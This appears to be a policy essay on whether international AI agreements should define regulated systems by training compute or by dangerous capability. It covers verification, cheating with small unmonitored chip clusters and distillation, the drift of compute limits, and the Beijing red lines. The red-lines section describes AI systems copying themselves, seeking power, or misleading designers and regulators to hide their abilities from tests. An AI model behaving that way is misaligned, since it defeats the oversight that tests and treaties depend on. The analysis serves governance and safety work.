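# Defining regulated AI systems in international agreements by dangerous capability instead of training compute

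## What a threshold in an AI agreement has to do

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several proposals for international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The agreements would have states limit, test or supervise the development of the most powerful systems, because these might help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, or might escape human control. States have not adopted any of the proposals so far.

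Each proposed agreement needs a rule that determines which AI systems it covers. Nearly all AI systems are irrelevant to such a treaty, including spam filters, translation tools and photo-sorting software. A treaty that restricted "dangerous AI" without a measurable test would let each government decide whether its own systems qualified, which would be almost the same as having no restriction. Drafters therefore choose a measurable quantity (the anchor) and set a value for it (the threshold). Most use the amount of computation used to train a model. The main alternative is what the trained model can do. Which anchor is better depends partly on the purpose of the threshold.

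### What crossing the line triggers

The duties range from declaration, the mildest, to prohibition, the strictest. Under declaration, a developer or its government reports that it plans a large training run or owns a large cluster of AI chips. A testing duty goes further and requires the developer to test the model before training it further or releasing it. Under monitoring, inspectors or devices watch the data centres where the work happens.

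Many proposals combine these duties. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found some with one threshold and others with two or three. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, only a joint international laboratory may develop models above a certain amount of computation, and nobody may develop models above a second, higher amount. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors propose the same two steps but define them by risk instead of computation. The joint laboratory takes over once risk stops being "tolerable", and development halts where risk becomes "unacceptable". How a threshold is defined and what happens when it is crossed are therefore separate choices, and people can disagree about one while agreeing on the other.

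If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a duty to declare takes some of the developer's time, while a ban keeps everyone from having the model. Heim and Koessler (2024) conclude in *Training Compute Thresholds* that crude measures of risk should trigger light, provisional duties, and that regulators should tie burdensome, final ones to better measures. A ban on training works only if both sides can tell before training starts whether the model will cross the threshold. A condition on release can wait for tests of the finished model, but by then someone could steal the model or use it in secret.

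### Counting computation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text is split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Training consists mostly of adding and multiplying numbers with a fractional part, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

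For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the parameters times the tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

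6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers used in the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the example run would take about 3,300 of these chips ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, because chips run well below their rated speed during training. The run's total is below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", but about six times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training. A developer knows every number in this calculation before training starts.

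Drafters can disagree about what to count toward the total. The rule of thumb covers pre-training, the long first run on a mass of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples and improve it in other ways. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these later improvements can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommend counting only pre-training, mainly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and re-measuring it each time would be impractical. Other drafters would count the later work too.

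### Testing what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems, so she gives it fifty programs with known security flaws. She first allows it one reply per program, and it produces a working attack on four. She then lets the same model run code, read the error messages and make a hundred attempts at each program, and it succeeds on thirty. The results differ because of elicitation, which is the effort a tester makes, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training, to bring out the best a model can do.

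A score therefore depends on both the model and the test procedure, and even the thirty is a lower bound, since a more skilled tester might reach forty. Scholefield and colleagues note that changes to the prompts alone can significantly shift a system's results. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements so that the test captures the model's full ability. The parties to an agreement must therefore settle how hard the tester has to try, which they would not need to do for a limit on computation.

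### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty, a limit or a ban applies. A capability threshold applies them at a level of demonstrated ability at a dangerous task. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

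Training compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability. Heim and Koessler describe how more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. They concede that none of these three relationships is tight. A compute threshold depends on all of them, while a capability threshold depends only on the last. That relationship is loose because the same ability does more damage where many capable people want to misuse it or where society has prepared badly.

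Risk thresholds are harder to apply than capability or compute thresholds because somebody has to estimate the probability of events that have mostly never happened. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, that researchers understand poorly how AI systems fail, and that companies know the models while governments know the attackers and the weak points in their own defences. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use that judgement to help set capability thresholds, although they regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. Training compute would be used only to select the models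 that developers must test.

Koessler and colleagues wrote for companies and their regulators, and their scheme may not carry over to a treaty. They rely on a regulator to check for risk estimates that flatter the company, but rival states have no common regulator. Risk thresholds work worst between rivals, because a state justifying its estimate would have to explain how vulnerable it is and what it knows about its enemies. That probably rules out risk as the basis of an agreement and leaves a choice between compute and capability, though a shared idea of acceptable risk may still help the parties decide where to set the threshold.

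### Five demands on an anchor

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful properties. One is that it rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold spares small firms. This matters more for domestic regulation than for a treaty. The other five reduce to four requirements for any measure used to set a threshold, and there is a fifth requirement because treaties last a long time.

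1. It tracks danger. The models above the line should be the ones that can do great harm. A poor anchor goes wrong in both directions, burdening harmless models and letting dangerous ones through.
2. It is known early enough, meaning before the act that the agreement restricts. Developers can calculate training compute from their plans. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, though testers could examine it again and again as its training compute grows.
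3. A rival can check it, without relying on the developer's word and preferably without learning the developer's secrets. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test, a rival can repeat the tests itself. For a closed model it needs the developer's cooperation.
4. It is hard to game. Changing the measurement should mean changing the danger. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute generally gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a lower score on a particular test may be able to get it while keeping most of the ability. A held-out benchmark, a test set that its owners keep private so that developers cannot train on it, closes off part of this route. Compute limits have gaps of their own, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) is a whole paper about finding and repairing them.
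5. It keeps its meaning over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed number of FLOP comes to permit more and more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that no agreement could hold back a given amount of compute, or a given capability, indefinitely. In their view it could buy time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

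The usual way to keep a threshold current is to revise it. Scholefield and colleagues describe one draft treaty whose parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, and Heim and Koessler have suggested updates as often as every couple of months. A domestic agency could perhaps manage that pace. In a treaty, however, every revision reopens the negotiation, and states that are behind in AI will want a different number from those that are ahead.

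The number chosen for a compute threshold is partly a convention, meaning a figure that holds because the parties agreed on it, though another would also have served. The initial compute thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread among people who broadly share a goal. Arms control already uses figures that are partly conventional, such as the "significant quantities" in which the International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material. People disagree about how far the same is true of capability thresholds.

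### Why a rival state is harder to check than a company

A government regulating a domestic company can demand records, enter buildings, question employees under threat of penalty, and fine the company or shut it down. It can also check the company's claims with its electricity supplier and chip seller. It cannot use these powers in another state without that state's consent, and the suppliers, police and courts there may all answer to the party under suspicion.

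The stakes are also higher in an international agreement, because a regulator can usually recover from missing one company's violation, while a state that misses its rival's violation may not. A state that holds back its AI industry while its rival secretly continues has weakened itself and may face much the same danger anyway. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. Verification, which the paper defines as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance, lets each side detect cheating and so deters it. It also lets an honest state prove that it is complying.

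An international agreement also faces stronger opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that attempts to evade an agreement come from governments with ample resources, which may run the AI projects themselves. Such a government could build a secret data centre, falsify the logs of a known one, or threaten staff who might talk. Inspectors can't simply ask to see everything, because model parameters and training methods are worth stealing and the same chips may run military work. The openness that would prove a state's compliance would also make it less secure, and Harack and colleagues treat this tradeoff as the central political obstacle to some agreements. Special hardware might ease the tradeoff by reporting only whether a rule is being followed. Harack and colleagues judged rules on data-centre computation unverifiable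 as of 2025, but they think such rules could become verifiable within about five years of serious effort.

When inspectors find evidence of a violation, no court settles the matter. Baker and colleagues list the available responses, which range from requests for clarification through sanctions to cyber or military attack. An inspecting state also has to work out whether a company broke the rules without its government's knowledge or with its approval. Ambiguous evidence is a problem even for a domestic agency, which can order another inspection, but rival states may never get anything clearer.

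According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector has to confirm that declared training runs happened as declared and comply with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A compute threshold requires all of this, and so does a capability threshold, because even perfect tests are no help with a model whose existence the inspector does not suspect. A capability threshold also requires further work. Scher and Thiergart describe this work for the case where one country evaluates another's model. The model under test must be the real one, both sides' secrets must be protected during the test, and the evaluation must measure what it should. States can share this work through joint testing, in which two or more of them design, run or interpret the evaluations together.

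## The case for defining regulated systems by training compute

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept that capability is a closer measure of danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task), has drafted an example international agreement that uses compute thresholds. Its commentary on the draft, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, acknowledges that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal. The institute chose compute because developers know how much a training run will use before it starts, but learn what the model can do only afterwards.

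### The timing argument

A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies already estimate its compute carefully in advance, as Heim and Koessler observe. Nobody can forecast a model's abilities nearly as well. Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small experiments, predict how far a larger run will lower a model's loss, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives two reasons why they are not enough to forecast abilities. Someone still has to work out which real abilities, such as designing a pathogen, a given loss implies. The curves also hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and both are improving quickly.

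A dangerous ability discovered only after training is hard to contain, because a trained model is easy to copy and takes few chips to run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors need to watch large data centres before a dangerous model is trained, and once it exists they also need to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett concludes that a successful agreement most likely has to stop dangerous models from being trained at all.

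Even people who don't want a ban have reasons to want rules that apply before training begins. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer needs strong security in place before a large run, or someone may steal the model during training. A developer is also unlikely to exceed a compute limit by accident, but it might learn that it had exceeded a capability limit only after testing the model.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) adds that evaluations cover only the dangers that testers have thought of. A compute limit holds back both foreseen and unforeseen abilities, provided they need a lot of compute. The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, chip registries and export rules that would prevent training above a set amount of compute.

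The timing argument is strongest if a single training run can take a model from harmless to catastrophically dangerous without warning, and weaker if dangerous abilities grow gradually enough for tests at checkpoints during training to detect them.

### A binding limit or a first filter

The institute and Al Ramiah's group want to use training compute to determine what states may build, while Heim and Koessler want to use it only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describing a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

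Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six advantages: it correlates roughly with risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game, is available early, can be verified externally and correlates with cost. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, renting the chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶ FLOP. They rate capability evaluations as better at tracking risk, similar on cost and worse on the other four criteria.

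Regulators in other fields already use easily measured quantities as first filters. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU AI Act similarly lets the provider of a model above its compute threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results.

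The two groups also disagree about where to set the threshold. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for higher thresholds, so that fewer harmless models are subject to them. In mid-2024 they called a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP very cautious, even for duties to report and test. The institute would impose the strictest duty, a ban, from 10²⁴ FLOP. It defends this by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Heim and Koessler's rule seems right if the worst outcome is bad but survivable, and the institute's is easier to defend if the worst outcome is human extinction.

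### The figures in the draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains three limits:

- No one may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires an advance report with all the training code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the facility. (One of the accompanying notes mentions only reporting for this band, but the article itself requires approval.)
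- No one may carry out post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training covers fine-tuning and similar work on a finished model, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

Developers need no permission for training runs below 10²² FLOP. The post-training limit exists because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. A coalition of states can't recall the published models, but it can try to stop people from modifying them heavily.

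Under the draft, capability matters in the middle band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition's technical staff may demand copies of a model during training and may pause the run if they find worrying abilities. Compute therefore serves as something close to Heim and Koessler's filter in this band, and triggers a ban above it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that its numbers have little support. It writes that "Unfortunately, nobody knows" how high a limit would be too high. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, either. The institute calls its main limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to produce either with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It chose a figure somewhat below the compute of two models that it describes as near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about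 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). It intends the gap as a safety margin, because it did not consider the frontier models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

The draft also has to say which chips need watching. It would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100s unmonitored, a set of chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The institute argues that a cheat with such a cluster would need 730 days to reach the ban. The draft agreement rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, and the sum follows from that speed:

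16 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days

This speed is the chip's peak with 16-bit numbers, so at that precision the calculation assumes that every chip runs at its peak for two years, which does not happen in practice. The draft's notes reach the same speed by assuming 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and half of peak performance. They describe this as realistic but optimistic. A cheat who used 16-bit numbers at half of peak would need four years. The 730 days is therefore a cautious estimate, close to the shortest time a cheat could expect.

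The same calculation shows that the post-training limit is easier to exceed with unmonitored chips. Someone with sixteen unmonitored H100s, worth half a million dollars, could download a powerful open-weight model and, after 73 days of modifying it, pass the limit of 10²³ FLOP.

### How far a fixed figure drifts in two years

A fixed compute limit loosens faster when algorithms improve faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 3-fold a year, and adds that recent data suggest a much faster rate. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what r² × 10²⁴ FLOP would have achieved at the start. The table gives the result for both ends of Barnett's range and for two illustrative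 rates in between, 6-fold and 16-fold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches after two years, in starting-date FLOP | Limit that would hold ability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 6-fold (illustration) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 16-fold (illustration) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
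| 60-fold (top of Barnett's range) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 hours |

At the slowest rate, the constant-ability limit falls by a factor of nine, and a treaty could probably still work if the parties revised it. At the 16-fold rate, the limit falls below 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts. A developer could then reach the ability that the ban originally excluded on unmonitored chips, without telling anyone.

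The drift also starts before the treaty takes effect, which the institute expected to happen one to two years after publication. Even if algorithms became only 3 times as efficient each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run would by then match 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of 2025-style training. That is about the compute used for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, so most or all of the margin below those two models would be gone. The draft's figures reflect the algorithms of mid-2025, so more than a year of this drift has already happened.

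Real progress is also less smooth than the table suggests. The draft agreement cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Unlike steady drift in a parameter, a jump of that size might give negotiators no warning.

Heim and Koessler partly defend compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold needs to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve, because the same capability may do less harm once society has prepared for it. Cheaper training also brings many small developers above any fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. These points are useful to a regulator deciding where to focus, but much less so if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence, since the institute doubts that any preparation would be adequate.

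### Ability that training compute misses

Heim and Koessler and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both cite Sara Hooker's 2024 critique of compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler say she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The institute cites her on the loose link between FLOP and capability, the poorly understood gains from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and unsettled questions about how to count FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that she misdescribes the laws that contain these thresholds, which use them mainly to trigger reporting and testing. That is a fair defence of a threshold used as a filter, but the institute can't use it, because under its draft nobody tests models above the threshold to see whether they are harmless.

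Post-training is the best documented of these gaps. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 10²³ FLOP, which is the draft's post-training limit. The draft would therefore allow about the usual amount of fine-tuning for such a model, and developers might still get much of the 5- to 20-fold gain that post-training can bring.

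Heim and Koessler expected such gains to stay limited, so that a small model would not overtake one with orders of magnitude more pre-training. Their data end in July 2024, before OpenAI released its o-series "reasoning" models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models become more capable when they run for longer, and a limit on training compute does not count that extra computation. The draft agreement allows people to keep running existing models, and its authors acknowledge early signs that progress may come to depend less on large training runs. Barnett replies that if dangerous capabilities require a lot of computation at the time of use, only large clusters will be able to supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. The reply is reasonable, but it would require inspectors to check what the chips are running as well as whether they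 are training models.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on text written by a stronger "teacher", and it is unclear whether the teacher's computation should count towards the student's total. Take a student with 50 billion parameters and a teacher with 500 billion that writes 3 trillion tokens for it. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the student takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold. Writing the text takes the teacher about two operations per parameter per token, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over three times as much. A recital of the EU AI Act suggests including the generation of synthetic data in the total. The draft agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so the teacher's computation appears to fall outside the count. Inspectors would see the student's training data, though, and could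 refuse to approve the run.

Near-frontier models trained with modest compute show how much these gaps may matter. The institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each used at most half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold written into law in 2024 could therefore miss models close to the frontier a year later, though these totals don't show how much of the two models' ability came from distillation and how much from better algorithms or data.

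### Revising the number and restricting research

Supporters of compute limits have two answers to drift. The first is to revise the limits. Under the draft agreement, the head of the coalition's technical body may change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

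Thirty days is fast enough to keep up with a steady change, since a 6-fold yearly fall is about 14 per cent a month. The veto is the weak point, because a state whose researchers had just found a more efficient method would have a motive to keep the old limit, and its rival might not learn why.

Someone also has to decide what the new limit should be. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts that would review the results of broad capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, the panel would lower the limit, adding a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The draft agreement also provides for evaluations of models in its monitored band, partly to keep the limits current. Both proposals for a binding compute limit therefore depend on capability tests to keep the limit calibrated. The tests need not be as reliable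 as a capability threshold would require, because a model's score does not determine whether that model is legal. But a coalition that could not agree on test results would also struggle to agree on a new limit.

The second answer is to slow the drift by restricting research. The draft agreement covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that work across scattered facilities, new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. A research division would decide which of this work to ban and which only to control. Training runs in the monitored band could use only techniques on an approved list, which would make it harder to exploit a secret discovery at that scale. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The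 draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

The draft presents this proposal as necessary but unwelcome. It estimates that even a 3-fold yearly fall would leave any tolerable inspection regime only a few years before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. Barnett goes further and thinks a government would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

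These research restrictions remove some of the compute approach's main appeal. Anyone can calculate a FLOP limit, but applying the research rules requires judging whether a method would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence. The rules are also harder to verify. Barnett notes that states which won't admit inspectors to military data centres may not admit them to classified research programmes either, and that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research. A simple compute limit would probably be short-lived, and adding research restrictions might make it last longer but would also make the treaty much more intrusive.

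### How much of compute verification exists today

Current rules depend on developers' own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical means of confirming how much compute a developer used or whether it had disclosed all its relevant training runs. He surveyed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and rated how close each was to being ready for use.

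The mechanisms that work now mostly depend on cooperation. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, but these records don't cover a company's own data centres or add up a customer's use across several providers. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but no one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Electricity readings can reveal that a large computing facility exists. On their own, they can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.

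A treaty would benefit most from a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts operations, but this exists only as a proposal. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which would disable part of it once an authorised allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried it. He concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

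The draft agreement relies first on inspectors stationed at declared data centres. They would use cameras and measure power and network traffic, and could have operators rerun declared work to confirm what it was. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow a model to run but make training it impractical. If these measures did not give enough assurance, operators would have to switch the chips off while inspectors watched. Most of these methods need no new technology, but they require more access to data centres than rival states have so far granted each other.

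Inspectors at declared sites can't see undeclared ones. According to the draft, intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000, but they may not find one with 1,000 and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. At the speed used in the 730-day calculation, 1,000 H100s would complete a prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP run in about twelve days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that clusters near its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. A much higher limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, would be far easier to police, because reaching it in twelve days would take 100,000 chips. But it would also permit more dangerous models, so the institute chose a lower limit and accepted that it would be harder to police.

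## The case for defining regulated systems by dangerous capability

A binding compute limit has to fall whenever somebody finds a way to train equally capable models with less compute, so its supporters end up proposing constant revision or controls on research. A capability threshold needs neither to keep up with more efficient training. If an agreement covers any model that can break into a well-defended computer network, it applies whether that ability comes from an enormous training run, a better algorithm, distillation from a stronger model or hours of reasoning at the time of use.

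### Closeness to harm

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference between compute and capability thresholds. The first is a general-purpose assistant trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using inefficient methods and text that contains little biology or computer security. It writes well but can't help anyone build a weapon. The second is a specialist biology model that took 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and can redesign a virus to spread more easily. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the assistant is illegal, while the biology model is legal if inspectors approve the training run. A capability threshold would prohibit the biology model and allow the assistant.

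President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower than for most models. The drafters still used compute as their measure, but they lowered the threshold because of what these models might do.

Demonstrated abilities also seem to influence governments and companies more than FLOP figures do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence", citing the model's effect on cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after.

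The best political argument for capability thresholds is that they are conditional. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that people can adopt conditional commitments without agreeing on whether the major risks are imminent, as long as they agree on what to do if a given situation arises. A government that expects dangerous AI next year and one that expects it in thirty years could sign the same capability treaty, because the second expects almost no burden from it for a long time, whereas a compute ban would burden both from the first day.

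The weakness is that states may find such a promise harder to keep than it was to make. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers charity, reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A state that signed because the dangerous capability seemed remote could look for a similar exit once its own model had that capability. A treaty reduces this temptation if it also binds competitors, but only to the extent that each side can see that the others are complying.

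Dangerous capabilities can also have good uses. A model that finds security flaws for attackers also finds them for defenders, so banning that capability takes away a useful tool. A compute ban also takes away useful tools, but without anyone having decided which capabilities are worth giving up.

### The wording of existing proposals

Most capability proposals follow the form given in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. One of his examples is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with this ability would have to make sure that consumers can't easily get such help from it, and would delay release or further development until that mitigation is ready.

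Sixteen AI companies accepted a looser version of this approach at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the central promise of these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, that each company would define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company may base its thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. The commitments also state that "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." They therefore allow capability thresholds but don't require them, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

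Twenty-seven countries and the European Union said at the same summit that they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In January 2025, the think tank The Future Society and its partners were still asking for concrete thresholds.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, produced firmer language in Beijing in March 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, list its five red lines:

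- No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties against biological and chemical weapons.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
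- No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The line on power concerns what a system does, so testers could not tell whether a system had crossed it by measuring ability alone. The line on deception protects the other lines, because a model that can hide its abilities can pass any test for them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists some of the same dangers, which suggests that the United States and China might agree more easily on a list of dangers than on a compute threshold.

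The Seoul commitments let a company keep a dangerous model if it has adequate safeguards, while the Beijing lines apply regardless of safeguards. The Seoul approach is probably better for a domestic regulator, because it lets people have useful models with protections. The Beijing approach has an advantage between rival states. Under the Seoul approach, an inspecting state would have to judge the other side's safeguards as well as its model, and safeguards are easy to switch off after the inspectors leave.

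Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, advise governments and companies on how to set thresholds. They recommend "adequate margins of safety" to allow for errors in estimating risk. They also recommend comparing what a person can do with the model against a suitable base case, so that testers can tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. The choice of base case matters because a model may tell a novice much that a chemist with a library already knows. Raman and colleagues want thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that take effect before harm occurs.

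Their list of intolerable risks is broad. A draft from November 2024 used categories of dangerous capability. The February 2025 version added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, partly because a narrow focus on catastrophic misuse could distract from harms AI already causes. That concern is reasonable for national law, but a treaty between rivals probably needs the narrower list, because China and the United States are far more likely to agree about pathogens than about which changes in social values are unwelcome.

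In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development. Each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He wanted the extra time to come before models "reach critical levels of capability". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explicitly links pace to capability. It treats pacing as a matter of when developers in a jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level.

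According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, the evaluators inside each company might use "a series of checkpoints" to judge work in progress. A checkpoint needs a trigger, and Amodei's June proposals name dangers that could serve as triggers. ypyl's summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), lists them as cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a compute threshold for these dangers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the government could legally block dangerous deployments.

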